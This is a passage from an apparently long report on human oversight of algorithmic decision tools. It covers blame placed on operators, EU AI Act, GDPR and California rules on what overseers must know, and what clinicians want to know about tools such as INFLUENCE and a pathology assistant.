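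One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged filters that set off the accident. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error.

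Elish sees the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. American news outlets concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. Elish adds that under US aviation rules the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the software does.

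Her most recent example involves a safety driver, whose whole job was oversight. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking in self-driving mode. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he would not rule out charges against the driver.

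One reply is that the operators in these cases did make serious mistakes. Elish accepts this about Three Mile Island, and the EDPS reports that the Uber driver was watching a television show on her phone. The conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues help divide the blame. The driver deserves some because she had a brake pedal and knew her job. Uber deserves some because it gave her a monitoring job that people do badly and switched off the system that might have stopped the car. The crumple zone idea is a useful warning against blaming only the nearest person, but it does not settle how much blame that person deserves.

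Elish herself limits the idea. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. She suggests this was partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the story broke, and partly because the technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction. She expects crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, and she writes about public perceptions of blame, particularly in America, not about legal liability. A caseworker who approves one wrong benefit decision will rarely make the news. Her risk is more likely to come from an internal inquiry into why she signed that ignores how many files she had that day. The EDPS recommends that organisations investigate the tools, procedures and workload before they blame the operator.

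### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Legislators can create the same problem on a larger scale. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and found two flaws. The policies require oversight that, on most of the evidence, people cannot provide reliably. As a result, they make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because a human is supposed to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can pass the blame down to frontline staff.

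Green, who does not want to leave decisions to algorithms, proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use one at all, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score on the screen was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This shows that professionals can sometimes tell good recommendations from bad ones, but not that they catch most of the bad ones.

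Sterz and colleagues respond that the evidence on human oversight is mixed and that nobody should dismiss it before defining what would make it effective. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Green's demand that agencies produce evidence before they rely on oversight. A better objection is that Green defines human oversight narrowly, as judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction, so his criticism does not apply to a safety officer who tracks errors across thousands of cases.

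His point about blame also holds if oversight works some of the time. An overseer who catches half of a tool's errors has done useful work, but her agency can still hold her responsible for the errors she missed.

### When the overseer has too much power

Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, worry that overseers can have too much authority as well as too little. In their main example, politicians introduce a job-centre algorithm partly to make support fairer between groups, and caseworkers make the final decision on each job seeker. A caseworker who doesn't know about this goal can undermine it through corrections that each look sensible.

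A simulation illustrated this with 506 housing records from Boston, using computer models in place of politicians and caseworkers. When the simulated caseworkers corrected some individual decisions, accuracy rose from 45 to 55 per cent. But the decisions also became more closely tied to the proportion of Black residents in an area, with a measure of this link rising from 6.65 to 7.99. The simulation shows only that this can happen. It involved no real overseers, and even the politicians' preferred model was less accurate than a coin toss would be on this data.

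Tschiatschek and colleagues still give sensible practical advice. They want overseers to have a clear scope and limits, and those in charge to explain the values behind the system. They also propose that organisations carefully review why some overseers often deviate from the algorithm.

### Giving reasons only for an override

Under that last proposal, an overseer who often disagrees with the tool must explain herself, but one who always agrees need not. Immigration officials who reject recommendations from the Home Office's IPIC tool face a similar burden.

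A small calculation shows how such a rule pushes people towards agreement. Suppose that an official can either accept a tool's decision or reverse it, and that she thinks the tool is wrong with probability *p*. She would give up *L* minutes of her time to avoid a wrong decision in either direction. Accepting costs her nothing in paperwork, but an override requires a report that takes *k* minutes. The expected cost of accepting is *pL*, and the expected cost of overriding is (1 − *p*)*L* + *k*. Overriding is the better choice for her only if

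*p* > 1/2 + *k*/(2*L*).

If an overseer can override the tool without writing a report, she does so whenever she thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right. If she has to write a report that takes 10 minutes, and she would give up 20 minutes to avoid a wrong decision, she overrides only when she is more than 75 per cent sure that the tool is wrong. If she is tired and would give up only 10 minutes, she never overrides.

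Besides creating paperwork, a report puts the overseer's name on the disagreement. She can blame the tool for a wrong output she accepted, but if she overrides it and is wrong, the report proves that the mistake was hers. Sterz and colleagues suggest, without data, that overseers who have to report an override may stay silent when they believe they could not explain it well. This would particularly affect experienced staff, who may recognise that something is wrong with a case before they can say what it is. The hotline workers' behaviour shows that a burden on overrides does not stop them altogether, but it does not show how many more wrong scores the workers would have rejected without that burden.

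Asking staff to explain their overrides discourages those that come from prejudice and can show developers where the tool fails. If the tool is usually right when staff disagree with it, a higher threshold for overriding will also improve decisions. But an organisation needs to know that the tool is usually right in those cases before it makes overriding harder, and it can't find out by studying only the overrides.

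It could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of all cases, whether the official accepted the output or not. At 10 minutes a report, this would take 100 minutes for every 100 cases, compared with 1,000 if she had to explain every decision. Her expected paperwork would be the same whichever way she decided, so the threshold would return to 50 per cent. Managers would also have some evidence of whether officials had looked at the cases they accepted.

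## What the law says an overseer must know

The oversight rules in the EU's AI Act deal with whether an overseer knows enough to disagree with a tool and has the power to do so. They place the duties on organisations, so an employee who oversees a tool has no duty under these rules to understand it. The Act does not expressly forbid an employer from asking staff for reasons only when they override a tool.

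The Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. These definitions come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. In the CT example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

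### Which EU duties apply now

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all AI systems and has applied since 2 February 2025, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, taking into account what their staff already know and where they use the system. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

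A company that runs a good course and never checks whether anyone learned from it therefore seems to comply.

The Act's stricter rules on oversight concern high-risk systems, and they do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them from the original general date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

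- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates. This probably includes the CT software, as a medical device.

Some overseers will wait longer for the documentation that the Act requires. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, provided that the design does not change significantly. If a bank installed a credit model in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, its staff would have no right to expect that documentation.

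The European Union also gave the European Commission until August 2027 to specify where existing product law offers equivalent protection. In those areas, the Commission may limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the provider's duties to supply instructions and to design the system for oversight. This power does not extend to Article 26, which covers the deployer's choice of overseers. So a hospital would still have to give its radiologist the necessary training, even if the software company no longer had to follow the Act's list of what to tell her.

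An operator who oversees warehouse robots may be less well covered. The amendments move machinery out of this part of the Act. The Commission must write the Act's design requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028, but it does not have to include Article 26.

### What the provider must supply

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* (text as consolidated on 27 July 2026), these instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, how the provider measured that accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. If the CT software company knows that its product often misses small bleeds, it should have to disclose that in the instructions.

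Other items are conditional. The provider must report how well the system performs for particular groups of people, and describe its training data, only "when appropriate". It must describe features that help to explain an output only "where applicable". A provider whose tool offers no explanations could probably leave that item out, although Article 13 also requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

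These instructions go to the deployer, and Article 13 does not require a hospital to pass them on to its radiologists. Article 14 deals with the overseers themselves. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out five things that the provider must enable them to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance.
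- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

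Point (a) calls for system-level information, since nobody can learn a tool's limitations from one case. Point (c) concerns the individual output and comes closest to requiring a case-level explanation, but an overseer may be able to interpret a score correctly without knowing what produced it. For example, a radiologist can know that a score of 0.2 means a 20 per cent chance of bleeding without knowing which part of the image led to it.

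Point (b) is an odd requirement for a software company because it concerns the overseer's own habits. A provider might print a paragraph about automation bias in the manual or show a warning on every screen, and Article 14 does not specify which would be enough. It also requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias, which may or may not help them resist it.

Points (d) and (e) concern the overseer's powers, and their importance depends on the arrangement. A judge who receives a risk score must be able to disregard it but has little use for a stop button, whereas the warehouse operator may depend on one.

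"Enable" is also weaker than "ensure". A provider can meet Article 14's requirement by designing a clear display and writing a good manual, even if a hurried overseer reads neither.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, so these overseers know exactly what their task is. But the two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match there could lead to someone being wrongly detained.

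### What the employer must supply

Article 26(2) deals most directly with the overseer's position. In the July 2026 wording, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, it requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Authority is the clearest of the four requirements. Managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides of a high-risk system, as some did in the Polish employment offices, would probably put their office in breach of Article 26(2). Support is vaguer, but it could reasonably include time. If it does, an employer who allows 7.5 seconds to check each exam answer would have trouble showing that it had provided enough support.

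The article defines none of these words. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who is in charge, but not whether that person understands the tool.

The Act gives less guidance on what an overseer should check. Article 14 sets the general aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff to carry them out. A company that sells a grading tool could recommend that tutors look at borderline marks, but the Act does not oblige the professor to tell the tutors which errors matter most to him.

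The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires a deployer to act if it has reason to think a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The overseer will often be the first to notice such a risk, so in practice she needs to know what counts as one and whom to tell.

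### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and affects many of the same decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

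Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on what the human did. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a tool's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. By requiring competence, the guidelines imply that the reviewer must understand the tool, but they do not list what she has to know about it.

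The 2023 SCHUFA ruling shows how a human decision-maker's ignorance can matter in court. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that its business partners made the actual decisions. The Court of Justice ruled that the score still counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

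The Court reasoned in part that the alternative would leave a gap in people's protection. SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain, and the bank could not have explained the score because it generally would not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The ruling means that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone sign off on the decision. It leaves open how heavily that person must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. A loan officer's high rate of agreement with the score would not settle whether she relied on it heavily enough, so a court would need evidence of what she looked at and what she knew.

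The GDPR may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025, in the same package as the changes to the AI Act. Parliament and Council were still negotiating the GDPR amendments in August 2026.

### California's three-part test

California's legal definition includes what the reviewer must know. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

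The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the test for involvement. The human reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
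- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A reviewer has to meet all three conditions to count as human involvement. Suppose a letting company scores prospective tenants. An agent counts if he understands the score, reads the applicant's references and has the authority to accept her despite a low score. If nobody has explained the score to him, he doesn't count, even if he has that authority.

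Without human involvement, a business must generally notify people before it uses the technology, let them opt out, and on request explain the technology's logic and the outcome for them. There are exceptions to the opt-out, including one for businesses that offer a human appeal. A company can therefore avoid these duties by giving its reviewers knowledge and authority, which is a better incentive than exempting companies whose reviewers only sign off on decisions. But applicants then lose their right to an explanation under these rules, and they have no easy way to find out whether the reviewer is competent.

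The agent can also meet the first condition without knowing how often people with low scores turn out to be reliable tenants. Knowing that the company treats scores below 600 as high risk is enough to know how to use the score. Article 14 of the AI Act requires more, because it mentions the system's limitations.

The California Privacy Protection Agency originally planned wider rules. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that an earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which would have included many tools that only advise. The agency narrowed this to focus on higher-risk uses and make the rules simpler to implement. It also removed insurance and criminal justice from the list of significant decisions, leaving finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Finally, it dropped a requirement for businesses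 to identify, in their risk assessments, their policies, procedures and training for using the technology, so businesses may now merely consider introducing them.

One commenter asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to clarify how it would evaluate human involvement in practice, especially at businesses with few staff. The agency defended the definition, saying it addresses a higher-risk use. Until regulators or courts apply the test, businesses will have to judge for themselves whether a reviewer knows enough.

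### Who must be able to explain a decision

In the UK, the ICO's guidance *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* addresses the overseer's knowledge indirectly, by setting out who in an organisation has to contribute when someone wants an explanation. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because of changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act.

The guidance calls the person who uses a model's result in her daily work the "implementer". If the model is simple, she can draw an explanation from it directly. Otherwise she needs an additional tool, such as one that shows how much each factor contributed to the result. She then considers the explanation alongside other evidence before she decides. If a vendor supplied the system, the organisation should make sure the vendor trains and supports implementers well enough for them to understand the model.

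Other people need different amounts of detail. Senior managers need a high-level understanding of the system and the kinds of explanation it can produce. Compliance staff who handle a complaint need to know more about how the decision was made and how to explain it to the person affected. The development team has to build and test a system that others can extract explanations from. An organisation that buys a tool is still primarily responsible for ensuring that the tool can produce an appropriate explanation, and may have to run a second model alongside it to do so.

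The ICO guidance is the most demanding of the four on case-level reasons, because an implementer who has to explain a refusal to the applicant must first understand it. But the ICO wrote the guidance to benefit the people who receive decisions, and an explanation that satisfies an applicant might not help a caseworker notice that the tool had misread the file.

### The four needs compared

The laws agree most closely on authority and have least to offer on the task itself.

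| What the overseer needs to know | EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | GDPR, Article 22 and guidelines (now) | California (from January 2027) | UK guidance (under review) | What none of them covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her task | A general aim of reducing risk; oversight measures described by the provider; a two-person check for remote biometric identification | Consider all the relevant data | Review the output and other relevant information | Weigh the model's result with other evidence | Which cases to check first and which errors matter most |
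| Her responsibility | Power to override or stop the system; authority and support from the employer | Authority to change the decision | Authority to make or change the decision | A defined part in explaining decisions | Whether she will take the blame for a wrong override or for an error she accepted |
| The system's limits | Instructions on accuracy and known risks; a system that enables her to understand its limitations | Competence, with no list of facts she must know | How to interpret and use the output | Enough training to understand the model | A required test of what she has understood |
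| The reasons in one case | Ability to interpret the output; explanatory features only "where applicable" | No separate requirement for the reviewer | Nothing beyond interpreting and analysing the output | An explanation drawn from the model or an added tool | Evidence that the explanation helps her catch errors |

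## Knowing what the system can and cannot do

Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk tools apply, providers will have to disclose a tool's accuracy and known risks. Professionals who work with such tools also want information that the Act does not list, such as how the tool's mistakes compare with their own.

### Getting to know a tool like a colleague

If a pathologist knows that a colleague tends to grade cancers severely, she can allow for that when she asks him for a second opinion. Pathologists wanted similar knowledge about an AI assistant in *Hello AI*, for which Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI model's predictions for prostate cancer. They wanted to know the assistant's strengths and limitations, its "point of view" and its design objective, which is what its developers had optimised it to do.

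The team was based at Google and later had to write introductory material for such an assistant. In their account of that work, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, they spell out what pathologists had asked for:

- Capabilities and limitations: how well the assistant performs overall, and on the kinds of case that people find difficult.
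- Functionality: what information it uses, such as whether it has the patient's history.
- Medical point of view: whose judgments served as the correct answers in training, and whether the assistant leans towards severe or lenient grades.
- Design objective: for example, whether the developers cared more about missed cancers or false alarms, and whether they meant the assistant to work alone or with a person.

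Here, the assistant's "point of view" means how it tends to grade. If the specialists who labelled the training images graded strictly, the assistant will tend to grade strictly too.

The developers could not answer some of these questions. Pathologists asked how the model coped with difficult samples such as crushed tissue, but nobody had recorded which images showed crushed tissue, so the team could not calculate the model's accuracy on them. The team added labels of this kind later, mainly in the hope of improving the model. Knowledge of the model's stranger errors was scattered among the engineers. For instance, the model might mark half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which a pathologist would never do.

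The wording of a question also mattered. An engineer on another project, asked to describe his model's inputs, wrote "images and metadata". When the researchers then asked what information a doctor would normally consider that the model did not receive, he gave a much more useful answer, including that the model had not learned how the disease progresses over time. A hospital that asks a vendor about a tool's limitations could get a vague reply because the vendor never measured them, or because nobody asked in terms that a doctor would use.

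Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) report similar requests from another field in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*. They showed 12 health professionals and four students a tutorial about a tool that assesses how well stroke patients move. The tutorial gave standard performance scores, but participants also wanted benchmarks to compare them with, an explanation of the tool's practical benefits, and a chance to try it out. Because participants learn to trust colleagues by working with them over time, they suggested repeated trials with the tool.

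### Whether the tool suits the patient

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews conducted in 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Most of them thought clinicians should be able to compare a patient with the people whose records trained the tool. One clinician wondered whether a model trained only on cancer patients in category N1 would still suit a patient in N2, where the cancer has spread further into the lymph nodes. Another said doctors lose sight of exclusions such as pregnancy and obesity in practice.

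Clinicians also wanted to know how many patients the training data covered, because they associated more data with a better model. That is a fair rule of thumb, but data from many patients helps little if those patients differ from the ones in the clinic.

INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will return after treatment, illustrates both concerns. In *Improved risk estimation of locoregional recurrence, secondary contralateral tumors and distant metastases*, Völkel, Hueting and colleagues (2021) explain that Dutch guidelines recommend the same yearly check-ups for nearly all patients in the five years after curative treatment, and that individual estimates could spare some of them unnecessary visits.

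According to Mingels and colleagues, a 2022 review of online tools applied INFLUENCE to decisions about primary therapy instead, which led to inadequate treatment recommendations. They do not report that any patient received the wrong treatment because of the review.

A doctor could make the same mistake. *The value of time-dependent risk predictions in a screening context* lists radiotherapy, chemotherapy and endocrine therapy among the details a user enters. A doctor could enter the same woman twice, with and without chemotherapy, and compare the two risks. But doctors tend to give chemotherapy to women whose cancers are more dangerous, so the difference between the estimates would reflect both the effect of the drugs and the reasons for prescribing them.

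Van Maaren, van Uden and colleagues, who developed the current version, now warn in *The INFLUENCE 3.0 model* that it "should not be used for treatment decision-making". *Belgian validation of the INFLUENCE 3.0 model* (van der Vorst, Grimberg and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the model's purpose as helping patients and doctors decide on surveillance. Few doctors will read either article before they open the online version, so it needs to carry the warning too.

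INFLUENCE can also mislead doctors who use it for its proper purpose. The original version learned from more than 37,000 Dutch patients diagnosed between 2003 and 2006. *Predicting the risk of locoregional recurrence after early breast cancer* describes a test on 6,520 patients in southern Germany, in which the tool generally underestimated the risk that the cancer would return in or near the breast. It still ranked patients by risk about as well as it had in the Netherlands. Its C-statistic, which is roughly the chance that it gives a higher risk to a patient whose cancer returns than to one whose cancer doesn't, was 0.73 for the German patients and 0.71 for the Dutch ones. If a German clinic had used the tool to offer extra check-ups to everyone above a fixed level of risk, it would probably have offered too few, and the C-statistic would not have revealed the problem.

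### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Most of the Dutch clinicians knew the standard measures of performance but had trouble using them. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the C-statistic for a yes-or-no outcome. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be bad for a particular question if it missed too many cases or raised too many false alarms. Several participants preferred counts of false positives and false negatives, which doctors already know from training.

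Suppose a tool screens 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are ill. It flags 16 of the ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones.

- It is right about 898 of the 1,000 patients, so its maker could advertise an accuracy of 90 per cent.
- It raises 114 flags, of which only 16 are right. That is 14 per cent.
- It leaves 886 patients unflagged, of whom four are ill. That is about one in 220.

Six out of seven flagged patients are healthy, but a doctor who has heard only that the tool is 90 per cent accurate might assume that a flagged patient is almost certainly ill. She might also be impressed by the 90 per cent figure, although a tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 98 per cent of these patients while missing all 20 who are ill.

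The 14 per cent also depends on where she works. In a specialist clinic, 200 of 1,000 patients might be ill. If the tool still flagged 80 per cent of the ill and 10 per cent of the healthy, it would raise 160 correct flags and 80 false ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be right. A doctor who moved from the clinic to the screening programme would need to be much more sceptical of the tool's flags. This is another reason to ask whom the developers tested the tool on.

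Even with the right figures, an overseer may not know what to do. Cai and colleagues found that pathologists could not use standard metrics to decide how to work with an AI assistant, partly because they did not know how often they made the same mistakes themselves. A pathologist who learns that the assistant misgrades a certain kind of tumour one time in five should rely on it more if she misgrades that kind one time in three, and less if she almost never does.

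The researchers therefore compared the model with general pathologists. The model was better at telling grade group 1, the mildest category of prostate cancer, from grade group 2, where pathologists tended to grade too severely. The researchers advised pathologists to start from their own impression and, if they were unsure between the two grades and the assistant chose grade group 1, to consider its suggestion carefully. In feedback after a later trial, pathologists rated this advice as the most useful part of the material.

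The comparison took extra work because the developers had to measure the users as well as the model. Few employers will have such figures for their own staff, and some staff would resent being measured. But without these figures, the advice to "rely on the tool where it is strong" is hard to follow, because the person checking the tool needs to know where it is stronger than they are.

### Missing nothing or avoiding false alarms

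Most screening tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the tool raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also raises more false alarms. In the table, the middle row shows the tool from the example, and the other two rows show what might happen if its developers moved the threshold. The numbers are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| Design objective | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Share of flags that are right | Ill patients left unflagged | Overall accuracy |
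|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss as few as possible | 19 of 20 | 294 of 980 | 6% | 1 in 687 | 71% |
| A compromise | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 14% | 4 in 886 | 90% |
| Avoid false alarms | 10 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 50% | 10 in 980 | 98% |

The tool that misses half of the ill patients has the highest overall accuracy because healthy patients are much more common. A hospital that compared products by overall accuracy would choose this tool.

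The two extreme versions also need to be checked differently. If the developers tuned the tool to miss as little as possible, an overseer can spend nearly all her time on the flags, but 94 per cent of them are wrong, so she may stop taking them seriously before she reaches a patient who is ill. If they tuned it to avoid false alarms, the flags take little time, and the danger is the ten ill patients among the 980 whom the tool passed as healthy. Checking 80 of the 980 at random would find, on average, fewer than one of the ten, so she would need some other reason to look at a case, such as a symptom that the tool does not take into account. An overseer who did not know the design objective could easily concentrate on the wrong group.

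The pathologists at Google were much more troubled by missed tumours than by false alarms, since a pathologist would review a false alarm but might never look again at a tumour the assistant had missed. The developers then adjusted the model to put more weight on not missing tumours. But some pathologists found it particularly alarming when the assistant wrongly assigned the most severe cancer pattern, because that can change a patient's treatment.

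Paige, a company that makes AI for pathology, defends the same choice to favour sensitivity. Its *AI is Not Here to Replace You* acknowledges that this can produce more false positives, but claims that an expert can recognise them "with a glance". Paige is offering reassurance about its own product. The claim may be true of a few flags on a slide, but it is less convincing for a ward where alarms sound all day. Many of the hospital clinicians interviewed for *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) worried about alarm fatigue and feared that prediction tools would make it worse.

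### Warnings and detail

The Dutch participants agreed that a tool should come with clear warnings about when not to use it. The AI experts complained that developers often fill in the section on limitations too vaguely. They said this is partly because someone with no clinical background cannot easily judge which limitations are critical, so developers and clinicians need to write the warnings together.

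The AI experts and clinicians disagreed about what should happen when a doctor ignores a warning. Some AI experts thought it safest for the software to refuse to make a prediction for a patient outside its scope. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves whether to use it for such a patient. One argued that a strict age limit would be a mistake because a 72-year-old may be fitter than her age suggests. Pop-up warnings were a possible compromise, but clinicians expected colleagues to tire of them or click past them without reading.

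Both sides have a point, because some limits concern degree and others concern purpose. An age limit is often a matter of degree, and a doctor who has examined the patient may have good reason to go slightly beyond it. A limit on purpose leaves less room for clinical judgment. INFLUENCE was not trained to predict which treatment would suit a patient, and a doctor's knowledge of the patient does not change that. It seems reasonable to let clinicians override limits of degree, with a warning, and to make it difficult to use a tool for a purpose it was not built for.

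Participants also wanted the information in layers, with a short summary inside the software and more detail on request. None of the three existing document formats that the researchers showed them seemed sufficient on its own. Clinicians said the summary must be short because they or their colleagues would not have time to read much else. The people who took part may have been unusually willing to read, since 18 of the 26 clinicians the researchers invited declined, eight of them for lack of time.

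Clinicians' requests also depended on what they already knew about. Before seeing an example, the AI experts raised class imbalance, where some groups or outcomes are much more common than others in the training data. The clinicians called it very important after seeing it in one of the documents. Mingels and colleagues acknowledge that many clinicians seemed to lack a deep understanding of AI, which may have limited their ability to describe their needs. A list of users' requests is therefore likely to leave out some things they would want if they knew to ask.

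### Whether facts about the tool matter more than reasons for a case

*Hello AI* found that pathologists' interest went "far beyond" the reasoning behind particular predictions, which is good evidence that they wanted to know about the AI assistant as a whole. People often start from this finding when they argue that overseers need system-level information more than case-level explanations. However, it does not show that the pathologists could do without case-level reasons, and the interviews did not compare how well people diagnosed with each kind of information.

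Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians from the intensive care unit and emergency department of a children's hospital in Toronto. The clinicians said that a model's overall accuracy was not enough. They wanted to know where it might fall short, for example because it had no access to part of a patient's history, and would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it underperformed. They also repeatedly asked which facts about a patient had led to a prediction, so that they could compare those facts with their own judgment and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues.

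The researchers' questions may explain much of the difference. Cai and colleagues asked pathologists what they wanted to know when they first started using an AI assistant. Tonekaboni and colleagues asked intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not thought was at risk. A clinician in that position would ask what had set off the alarm, because she has a few minutes to decide about one patient and no time to study the tool.

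Pathologists also ask for case-level reasons, so medical specialty doesn't explain the request. In *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2022), four pathologists with an average of 21 years of experience expected to be able to trace an AI diagnosis back to the evidence for it.

A more basic reason to doubt that either kind of information matters more in general is that each can reveal errors that the other cannot. Suppose a doctor uses INFLUENCE to choose a treatment, and the screen shows that tumour size and lymph nodes account for the high risk. That explanation looks sensible, but it wouldn't reveal that she is using the wrong tool. A doctor who knows that 14 per cent of flags are right still doesn't know which 16 of her 114 flagged patients are ill. She needs to know about the tool to decide whether to use it and where to look, and about the case to decide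 what to do for the patient.

Faas and colleagues ran workshops in 2025 with graders rather than clinicians, and the graders also wanted both. But the workshops had only twelve participants, so they are weak evidence that the clinical findings extend to other professions.

### What changes with experience

Most of these people were experienced professionals but new to the tool. Tonekaboni and colleagues described tools that their participants had never used, and Lee and colleagues studied a first introduction to a tool. The Dutch clinicians had all come across AI at work, but they gave feedback on documents about an example model. The participants' answers show what professionals want before they start using a tool, and their needs may change after a year of using it.

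Ten clinicians in Toronto said familiar performance figures mattered to them at first, but they thought they would keep using a tool only if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients. All ten wanted to develop a sense of when it was working and when it was limited.

The trial of the Google assistant offers some evidence from people who had used a tool for longer. Twenty pathologists graded biopsies with and without it over eight weeks. They read the introductory material beforehand and received a short reminder every week. Of the 17 who gave feedback at the end, only nine mentioned the advice about grade groups 1 and 2. With the assistant, those nine graded 78 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 72 per cent for the other eight. Without it, the two groups scored about the same, at 71 and 69 per cent.

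This suggests that knowing a specific strength of the tool helped people use it. But Cai and colleagues made the comparison only after the trial, and they accept that it cannot establish cause. Pathologists who remembered the advice may have paid more attention to the assistant throughout. One participant found the material hard to absorb before seeing the tool in action, and another wished they had reread it after a couple of weeks. Both comments suggest that system-level information remains useful after the first day and may make more sense then.

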